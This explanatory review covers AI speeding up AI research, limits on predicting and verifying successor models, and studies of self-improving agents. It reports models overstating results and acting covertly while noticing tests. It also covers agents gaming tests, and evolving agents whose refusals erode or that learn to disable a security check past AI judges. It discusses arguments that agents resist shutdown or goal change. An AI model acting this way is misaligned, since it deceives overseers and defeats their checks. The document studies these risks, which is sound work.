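The models start from full automation, so it matters how near that is. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index that rates AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (AI does the work entirely alone). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work had reached level 5.

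According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Using real records helps because a list made from memory could easily omit the tedious parts of the job. But Claude was judging its own contribution, so any tendency to overrate AI work could affect every category.

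Even an accurate figure for the share of work done by AI would not be enough to calculate the speed-up. Suppose the 26% refers to working time and AI makes that part instantaneous. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole job is only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher because AI also helps with the rest, or lower because people must check its work. To get a tenfold speed-up in this way, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the working time.

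OpenAI measures effort instead. Help Net Security reports that, by OpenAI's count, agents did 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June they had still done less work than people. The median researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them at public prices. These figures measure inputs, so a researcher who launches four agents and discards the work of three raises the count just as much as one who uses everything. Researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

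### Can agents do the research itself?

Other groups have tested agents on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

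The test covers only one technique, so the numbers might have been quite different with another. It also becomes outdated quickly. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so it is hard to tell how much they discovered themselves.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and authors might judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, but they also know better than any outside reviewer what a good answer looks like.

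*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the companion post to that study, points out that most benchmarks use narrow, easily verified tasks, which are the ones on which agents improve fastest. Forecasts that extrapolate from these benchmarks may therefore give dates that are too early. However, a laboratory that delegates all its engineering to agents can speed up a great deal even if they contribute no good ideas of their own.

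### Has progress already sped up?

Progress should accelerate if AI is speeding up AI research, but a single breakthrough can also accelerate it without any such feedback loop. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted straight lines and several curves to four measures of AI ability, and checked how well each fit predicted data that had been left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to one such breakthrough, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

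Trials with software developers measure the speed-up directly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced developers take 19% longer over their tasks. In a later trial, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Developers newly recruited for that trial took an estimated 4% less time. METR thought the true speed-up might be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of such studies. It also warned that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

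METR then spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and reported in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. It also saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

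This is the best outside evidence of feedback so far, but it has several weaknesses. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and the two versions show different amounts of acceleration. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's responds more to advanced mathematics. METR's researchers also disagreed on some points, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic blacked out much of the analysis, including the part on bottlenecks. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster.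 He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's pace of progress had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as developers in a METR study did, or much of their extra work may have gone into tasks that weren't limiting progress. The finding is also weak evidence about an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before.

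### Dated forecasts

Forecasters did not foresee that AI would double the pace of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic was also slow to recognize the doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

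Older predictions were further off. In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quoted Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, as saying that people were "very far" from models that could do fairly simple software tasks by themselves. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic published. The same article cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could download and adjust an existing language model on its own. By June 2026, large models could already build smaller ones without help, according to the Hindustan Times.

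Most forecasts of full automation now fall within the next two years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it met an earlier goal, an automated research "intern", on schedule in September 2026. These targets are partly plans, however, and OpenAI decides what counts as meeting them. Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance that an AI system will build its successor without people by the end of 2028.

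*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) relied partly on METR's measure of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. This length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025, then to 12 hours by the spring of 2026. It grew steadily through 2025, by eight- to tenfold a year, but METR is running out of tasks long enough to extend the trend. In June, Anthropic reported that METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Completing well-defined tasks half the time also doesn't show that a model can choose what to work on.

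Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation from METR's November findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR estimates an overall speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, AI is a useful tool, but people and chips still determine most of the pace. At the upper end, the feedback may already be strong. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work, but by autumn 2026 several companies' leaders were proposing to do so.

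## How well the behaviour of a successor can be predicted

Predicting a successor's behaviour can mean predicting an action, an outcome, a property or a frequency. When a new coding agent is about to replace an older one, an engineer might try to predict the next command it will type, which is an action, or whether the software it writes will work, which is an outcome. She might want to be sure that it will never delete a customer's files, which is a property, a claim about everything the agent could ever do. Or she might settle for estimating how often it tampers with a test in order to pass, which is a frequency. She can be confident about one of these while knowing almost nothing about another, and writers who disagree about whether advanced AI is predictable are often talking about different ones.

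### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, and his guess at the next move would be the same for either. He still expects Kasparov to win, and this belief has real content because the game could prove it wrong. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict any of the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can be confident of getting there.

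Vinge recognised that if you could foresee every move of a stronger chess player, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build something better at chess than they were. Likewise, anyone who designs a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what it will do. People in the field call this Vinge's principle.

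A reader who commented on the original post of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing mysterious in being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are inside. Another reader pointed out that knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict the result. If a player picked every move by lottery, using the odds you would have given for Kasparov, you would predict each move equally well for both players, but you would bet against the lottery player.

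In chess, you can predict the winner because you know the player's goal and skill. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into its code, but developers shape a trained model's goals through training and then infer from its behaviour what those goals are. If a friend driving you to the airport secretly wants to go somewhere else, their skill at driving makes you less likely to get there. Similarly, a more capable successor has more predictable results only if you are right about its goals. You can also predict the outcome correctly without knowing how it will be reached. Your friend may get you to the airport by running every red light, and an agent that reliably gets software to pass its tests may do so by editing the tests.

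### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the chess observation into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

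The middle steps are open to question, because an engineer with a copy of the system could run the copy on the same input and read off its decision without being clever. Even if the copy is what does the predicting, engineers do have copies, so they can predict this way. The main weakness of this method is that the copy has to receive exactly the inputs that the original will meet in the world, and nobody knows those in advance.

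The conclusion holds if the person mispredicts even one decision, whether or not that decision matters. When a chess program plays far better than its programmers, they can still know in advance that it will never make an illegal move, because they wrote the code that lists the legal ones.

Yampolskiy conceded that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions and sometimes predict the overall outcome. He quoted critics who thought people could foresee much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought people could predict much of the rest from its builders' values. That second prediction assumes that the builders succeed in giving it their values. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

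Yampolskiy also noted that a system can surprise people without being smarter than them. It may search a part of the problem that people find hard to think about, even if it is worse at the task overall. This matters more for the successors that companies are building now, which are better than people at some things and worse at others.

### Why no general test for harm can exist

A property is harder to establish than a single outcome because it must hold in every situation. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will do harm. The proof builds on an older result that the same is true of whether a program will stop.

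The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Suppose a checker always gave the correct answer. You could then write a new program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. It runs forever if the checker outputs "halts", and halts if the checker outputs "runs forever". When the new program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that is always correct can't exist.

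Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this to prove that no general procedure can detect harm either:

1. Suppose a harm checker always gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and then performs some definite harmful act.
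3. Since *T* is sealed off, it can't do any harm itself. The new program does harm if *T* finishes, and otherwise never reaches the harmful act.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. If the answer is "harmful", *T* halts on *I*. If it is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

The proof does not depend on what "harm" means, and it would work equally well for sending an email. Henry Gordon Rice had proved the general version in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can tell for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues added that people may not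 know when superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is also a property of this kind.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" calls a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to solve the harm problem, which is to decide whether a given program will cause harm, and no general procedure can do that for arbitrary programs. The paper extends this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, could include anything a program might receive. Under these assumptions, no general procedure can contain it.

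The theorem rules out only a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A strategy that blocks everything contains the machine but makes it useless. Less drastically, a checker could refuse every program that it can't prove harmless. It would never let harm through, but it would also refuse many harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that approximate solutions could make the error rate arbitrarily small.

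### Haider's five limits

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* lists the containment theorem as one of five limits on control. Complete control here means predicting everything a system does and guaranteeing that it meets its safety requirements in every possible scenario.

The first limit is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful consistent formal system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Haider compares these statements with self-contradictory orders such as "Disobey this order", which an AI disobeys by obeying, and concludes that explicit commands can't give absolute control. But this conclusion rests on an analogy and doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. People can't obey that order either, and it doesn't follow that they can't obey "never write to this folder".

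The next argument is about indeterminacy. Facts alone don't determine what ought to be done, and many philosophers doubt that any set of rules can capture moral judgement. For example, different moral theories imply different choices for a self-driving car that must choose between its passengers and a group of pedestrians. Haider infers that an AI with predefined ethical rules will eventually face a case that its makers did not foresee. That seems right, but many useful safety requirements don't depend on good moral judgement, so this problem doesn't affect them.

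Haider's argument about incorrigibility is that a system may have a motive to resist shutdown, because high intelligence does not imply good ethics and staying in operation helps with almost any goal. If the system can also rewrite itself, it may weaken whatever made it obey. Whether this happens depends on the system's design, so the argument could be true of one successor and false of another.

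The last two limits are theorems. Unverifiability is based on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. A program that requires proof of a successor's soundness therefore has trouble verifying one more powerful than itself. Alfonseca and colleagues proved the incomputability result.

Haider's conclusion is hard to deny, but partly because complete control is a demanding standard, since nobody has complete control of a dog or a power station either. The more moderate practical advice is to accept a small error rate and spend effort on detecting and limiting deviations.

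### Programs that people choose because they can check them

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* uses busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they halt, to illustrate how hard the general problem is. The record holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) published an early draft, nobody had yet proved that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever. Although no general method exists for deciding whether a program will halt, volunteers working together online settled the last of these machines in 2024.

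*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), mainly objects that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its operation, in which case the assumption behind the containment result would not hold.

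Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted programs as useless for superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty must take the whole state of the world as its input. The agents of 2026 partly support this argument, since developers give many of them a terminal through which they can write and run any program. But a person or a checker can review each program before it runs and refuse any that look unsafe. This replaces one impossible question about the agent with many smaller ones about the programs it proposes. CSER itself granted that AI systems may remain very hard to predict in practice.

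### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. It used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification firm, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

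РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to crash it, into exact specifications. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed in data, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote a new proof. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

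According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all. People would like the same kind of assurance about a successor, that a property holds in every case, including those nobody thought of.

The guarantee, though, is only that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could satisfy it and still return the wrong answer every time. As the New York Times reporter Cade Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, somebody has to write down how an application should behave before anyone can verify that it does, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people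 use it.

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found more bugs when researchers told it the rule that the software should have followed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. When it tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, it found all 21 if it was told the rule and eight if it had to infer the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code as an agent, it found 20 if it was told the rule and 11 if it was not.

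A successor is hard to verify formally because nobody has an exact specification of "does no harm". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one kind of proposal as asking for about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker broadly favoured AI that produces verified software but did not think it could replace work on AI safety.

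Verification is more promising for the rules by which a system changes itself. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can rewrite its own rules while running. A person or a language model may propose any change, but must attach a proof that everything that already worked will still work the same way. A small checker then accepts or refuses the change. One accepted change gave meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) now yields 24 by multiplication, while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. The checker refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

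Nobody has to predict what the proposer will come up with, and the proposer can be much cleverer than the checker, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Amin requires only a proof that a rewrite preserves a stated property, which is less than the proof of usefulness that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs. The approach works because "old expressions keep their meaning" is an exact property, and no one has yet stated nearly as precisely what a model should keep from one version to the next.

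### What testing offers instead

Most software runs without proof that it is safe. In their 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues remarked that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. They doubted that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, since it is harder to assume anything about the eventual behaviour of systems that learn.

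For AI models, developers rely mainly on testing, which gives a statistical estimate of how often a model misbehaves. A model that never misbehaves in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate of misbehaviour *p* above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, such a model could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. This bound holds only for the version tested, on similar tasks, and only if the model behaves in the trials as it does in use.

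A successor may perform very differently from earlier versions. When three Claude models reviewed the same code without hints in Anthropic's bug tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15, Help Net Security reports. Nobody could have predicted the last figure from the first. Even when the model stays the same, a new scaffold can greatly change the result, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A system that changes itself every day would need testing every day, and a weapon that keeps learning after approval raises the same problem.

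The tasks change as well. Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim about a system's general ability holds only relative to a particular mix of tasks, and that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make it false. This is because performance may collapse on some groups of tasks, which Majumdar calls cliff sets. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the tasks change, the average can move by at most 0.01, so a system that passed will fail only if it was already close to the pass mark. The problem is much more serious for claims about rare disasters, since a change in one task in 1,000 may be the difference between no disasters and several a day.

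Majumdar also applies Rice's theorem to a system that certifies its own general intelligence, and concludes that self-improvement which relies on such certificates is ill-posed. CSER's reply applies here too, because even if no method can certify every system, someone may still be able to certify a particular one. Developers can also avoid self-certification by judging each version with a test that it did not help write.

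An outside test can still leak into a successor's training data. Anthropic's researchers asked each model what it knew about the 21 bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 that became public later. Memory may therefore explain part of the later models' success on the older bugs. Some of the improvement is real, because on the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

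### When a model recognises the test

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen before and behave differently as a result. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert acts by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that such reasoning made covert acts less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from the models noticing the test. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models were telling tests from real use more often, and that reliable testing before release had become harder.

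This is worse for a series of successors than for a single model, because the measured rate of misbehaviour can fall from one generation to the next while the true rate stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, developers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If its successors behave no better but recognise 90% and then 99% of the tests, developers will measure 0.1% and then 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. A falling measured rate could therefore mean that alignment is improving, or only that the models are getting better at recognising tests. To tell the difference, developers would have to measure how often each version recognises a test, which is hard when a model does not state its suspicion.

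## Whether goals and safeguards survive repeated redesign

A test result applies to the version tested. If that version redesigns itself, its good qualities must carry over to each later version. The earliest theory on the subject suggested that a rational system would preserve at least its goals.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any system with a goal has reason to improve itself. Unlike a better tool for one job, a better version of the system helps with everything it does afterwards, so an improvement can be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of resources. By the same reasoning, the system should try to keep its goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the current agent would see the change as a disaster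 because it loves books.

He allowed that an agent might change its goal if the goal refers to itself, if storing the goal uses too many resources, or if the change helps in dealing with others (an agent known to be vengeful may get cheated less often). His argument also implies that an agent would have just as much reason to defend a goal that its developers got wrong.

Omohundro assumed that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that his conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose a chess program gets one point for each win and wins 60% of its games. It can rewrite its goal so that every game earns a point, even a loss. It would then have no reason to try to win, and might win only 10%. Let *u* be its present goal and *π* its present way of playing, and let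 *u′* and *π′* be what they become after the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues distinguished three ways of valuing the rewrite.

| Type of agent | What it calculates | Points per game if it keeps the goal | Points per game if it rewrites the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | new goal, new play: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u']$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | present goal, present play: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
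| Realistic | present goal, new play: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u]$ | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Everitt and colleagues concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current goal. Only the agent they call "realistic" does both, which gives it a reason to refuse changes to its goal. The "hedonistic" agent judges the result by whatever goal it would have after the change, so it rewrites its goal. The "ignorant" agent uses its current goal but doesn't foresee the effect on its behaviour, so it is indifferent to the change.

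Even that holds only for an agent that always chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four kinds of imperfection. If the agent has slightly wrong values, a wrong picture of the world or the wrong degree of patience, the resulting misalignment does not grow over time. If it sometimes picks a worse action than the best one, the misalignment can grow exponentially, because one of those actions may be a bad change to itself that makes further bad actions more likely.

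### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants its successor to share its goals still has to check that the successor does. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a difficulty with this check.

Their agent is very cautious. It reasons in a formal theory *T*, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only when *T* proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. You would think that no successor could be easier to trust. But by Vinge's principle the agent can't work out in advance everything that the successor will do, so it has to approve it on general grounds:

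1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So for any action it takes, *T* proves that the action is safe.
3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So any action it takes will be safe.

The agent can't use step 3, because it may rely only on what *T* proves, and *T* can't prove step 3 in general. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*. If *T* could prove step 3 for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So *T* can prove step 3 only for statements that it can prove anyway. The agent would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe beforehand, which is the work the successor was meant to do.

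The agent trusts proofs it finds itself but not the same proofs found by its successor. Once the agent has a proof of *P*, it has established *P*. If it knows only that its successor will have some proof of *P*, it has established that *T* proves *P*, but it has no general way to infer *P* from that.

This problem has several partial solutions. An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation is mathematically weaker than the last, which is the opposite of self-improvement. More elaborate constructions avoid this loss, but some of them suffer from the procrastination paradox. For example, if an agent must press a button at some point but it doesn't matter when, each version can put off pressing it because it has proved that its successor will make sure it gets pressed. As a result, the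 button never gets pressed.

Another approach uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later judgements. That guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how far to trust any particular version.

You can also avoid the problem by never replacing the program that checks the proofs, as in Amin's self-rewriting interpreter, but then the checker can't improve.

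In *Vingean Reflection*, a review of this work, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but defended the proofs as the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor smarter than itself. The work therefore applies only indirectly to neural networks. Its nearest practical lesson is probably that a model's approval of a successor that reasons as it does is weak evidence that the successor is safe, because the two may share the same mistakes.

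### Change without any intention to change

The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 comes from their weights, prompts, memory and tools. They have no separate formula for their goals that they could protect, so a change to any of these components can alter what they do, even if nobody meant to change their goals.

People can also change a system's character by choosing which versions to keep. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that when versions compete and people copy the successful ones, the traits that last are those that help a version spread, whatever its designers intended. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and win more customers. The amount of change depends on the number of generations, and AI generations can be very short.

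The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive meets all the conditions of this argument, but its designers could also use the archive to select for safety if they could measure safety as reliably as coding ability.

### Agents that learned from harmless work

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only an agent's memory and left its weights alone. Their agents did harmless web or household tasks, stored short lessons from them, and could look up the three most relevant lessons when they faced something new. The researchers then gave them requests that they ought to refuse. All seven models carried out more of these requests than they had before gaining experience. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

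The lessons covered only how to get things done, not when to stop. To check that their content was responsible, rather than the longer prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful tasks with the lessons, 38% with the extra instructions, and 37% with neither. When memory kept growing during use, the rate rose quickly and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

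Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a much larger effect in a coding agent. After the agent spent three rounds distilling strategies from its work on SWE-bench, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

One study simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. The agent's safety was stable through round 50 but collapsed in the round 60 test. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between those two tests, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. A developer who stopped testing after round 50 would have seen five good results and no sign of the coming collapse.

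Other changes had similar effects. When two models trained themselves for 200 steps on tasks they had created, their safety scores gradually fell. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps that a coding system followed. The winning sequence, which made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer, looked harmless. But the combining step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

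Attempts to restore the safeguards worked only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### How much of the harm comes from self-change

An agent can behave badly without having changed itself, so a fair test of self-modification compares the modified agent with an unchanged copy. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal-assistant agents a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent first did tasks it could learn from, and could rewrite one part of its scaffold: its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then froze each agent and gave it and an unchanged copy new tasks,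 all of which they could complete safely.

The changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their unchanged twins failed none. The zero is largely a product of how the researchers chose the tests, because they searched for cases in which only the changed agent failed. Across all the candidate tasks tried in that search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Self-change therefore raised the failure rate by about a third, which is serious but much less dramatic than the result on the selected tests. Even this increase comes from tasks that a program was revising to provoke failures. In the 720 selected tests, the changed agents also completed more of the work, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

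Faults in tools were the hardest to notice. One agent wrote a tool that left private details visible unless the user asked it to hide them. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from altered instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from altered tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool the agent calls.

### A harmful instruction that later versions kept

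Zhao, Shao and Das each used a fixed procedure to decide what the agent would store, rewrite or train on. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the agents changed but the improvement mechanism did not. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which agents can rewrite the code or instructions they use to produce successors, but the underlying models stay frozen.

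The paper takes its title from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable form, with a hidden back door. Whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, even from clean source code, it put the back door in again.

Roesner and Kohno tested whether someone could do something similar to a self-improving agent by supplying bad practice tasks, without modifying the agent directly. The agents could pass these tasks only by switching off a standard security check on web connections, which was reasonable for the researchers' test servers but dangerous almost anywhere else. Roesner and Kohno let the agents evolve for four to 12 generations, then gave them ordinary programming tasks that didn't require switching the check off.

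In the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, the evolved agents had written themselves an instruction to switch the check off, and they switched it off in all 30 attempts at the ordinary tasks. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the practice tasks never switched it off. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to corrupt. Its prompt tells it to avoid changes that suit only one benchmark. The attack worked only after the researchers altered that prompt, and then with only one of three models. The original prompt had no security purpose, so this protection was accidental.

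Reviewers inside the loop did not reliably help. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three AI judges did not block the instruction. In one run, the agent flagged the behaviour as bad security practice and proposed a fix, but the fix never took hold. When the researchers added a judge with power to veto insecure changes, it approved the change in the first generation, partly because the agent would otherwise fail the tests, but objected in the next.

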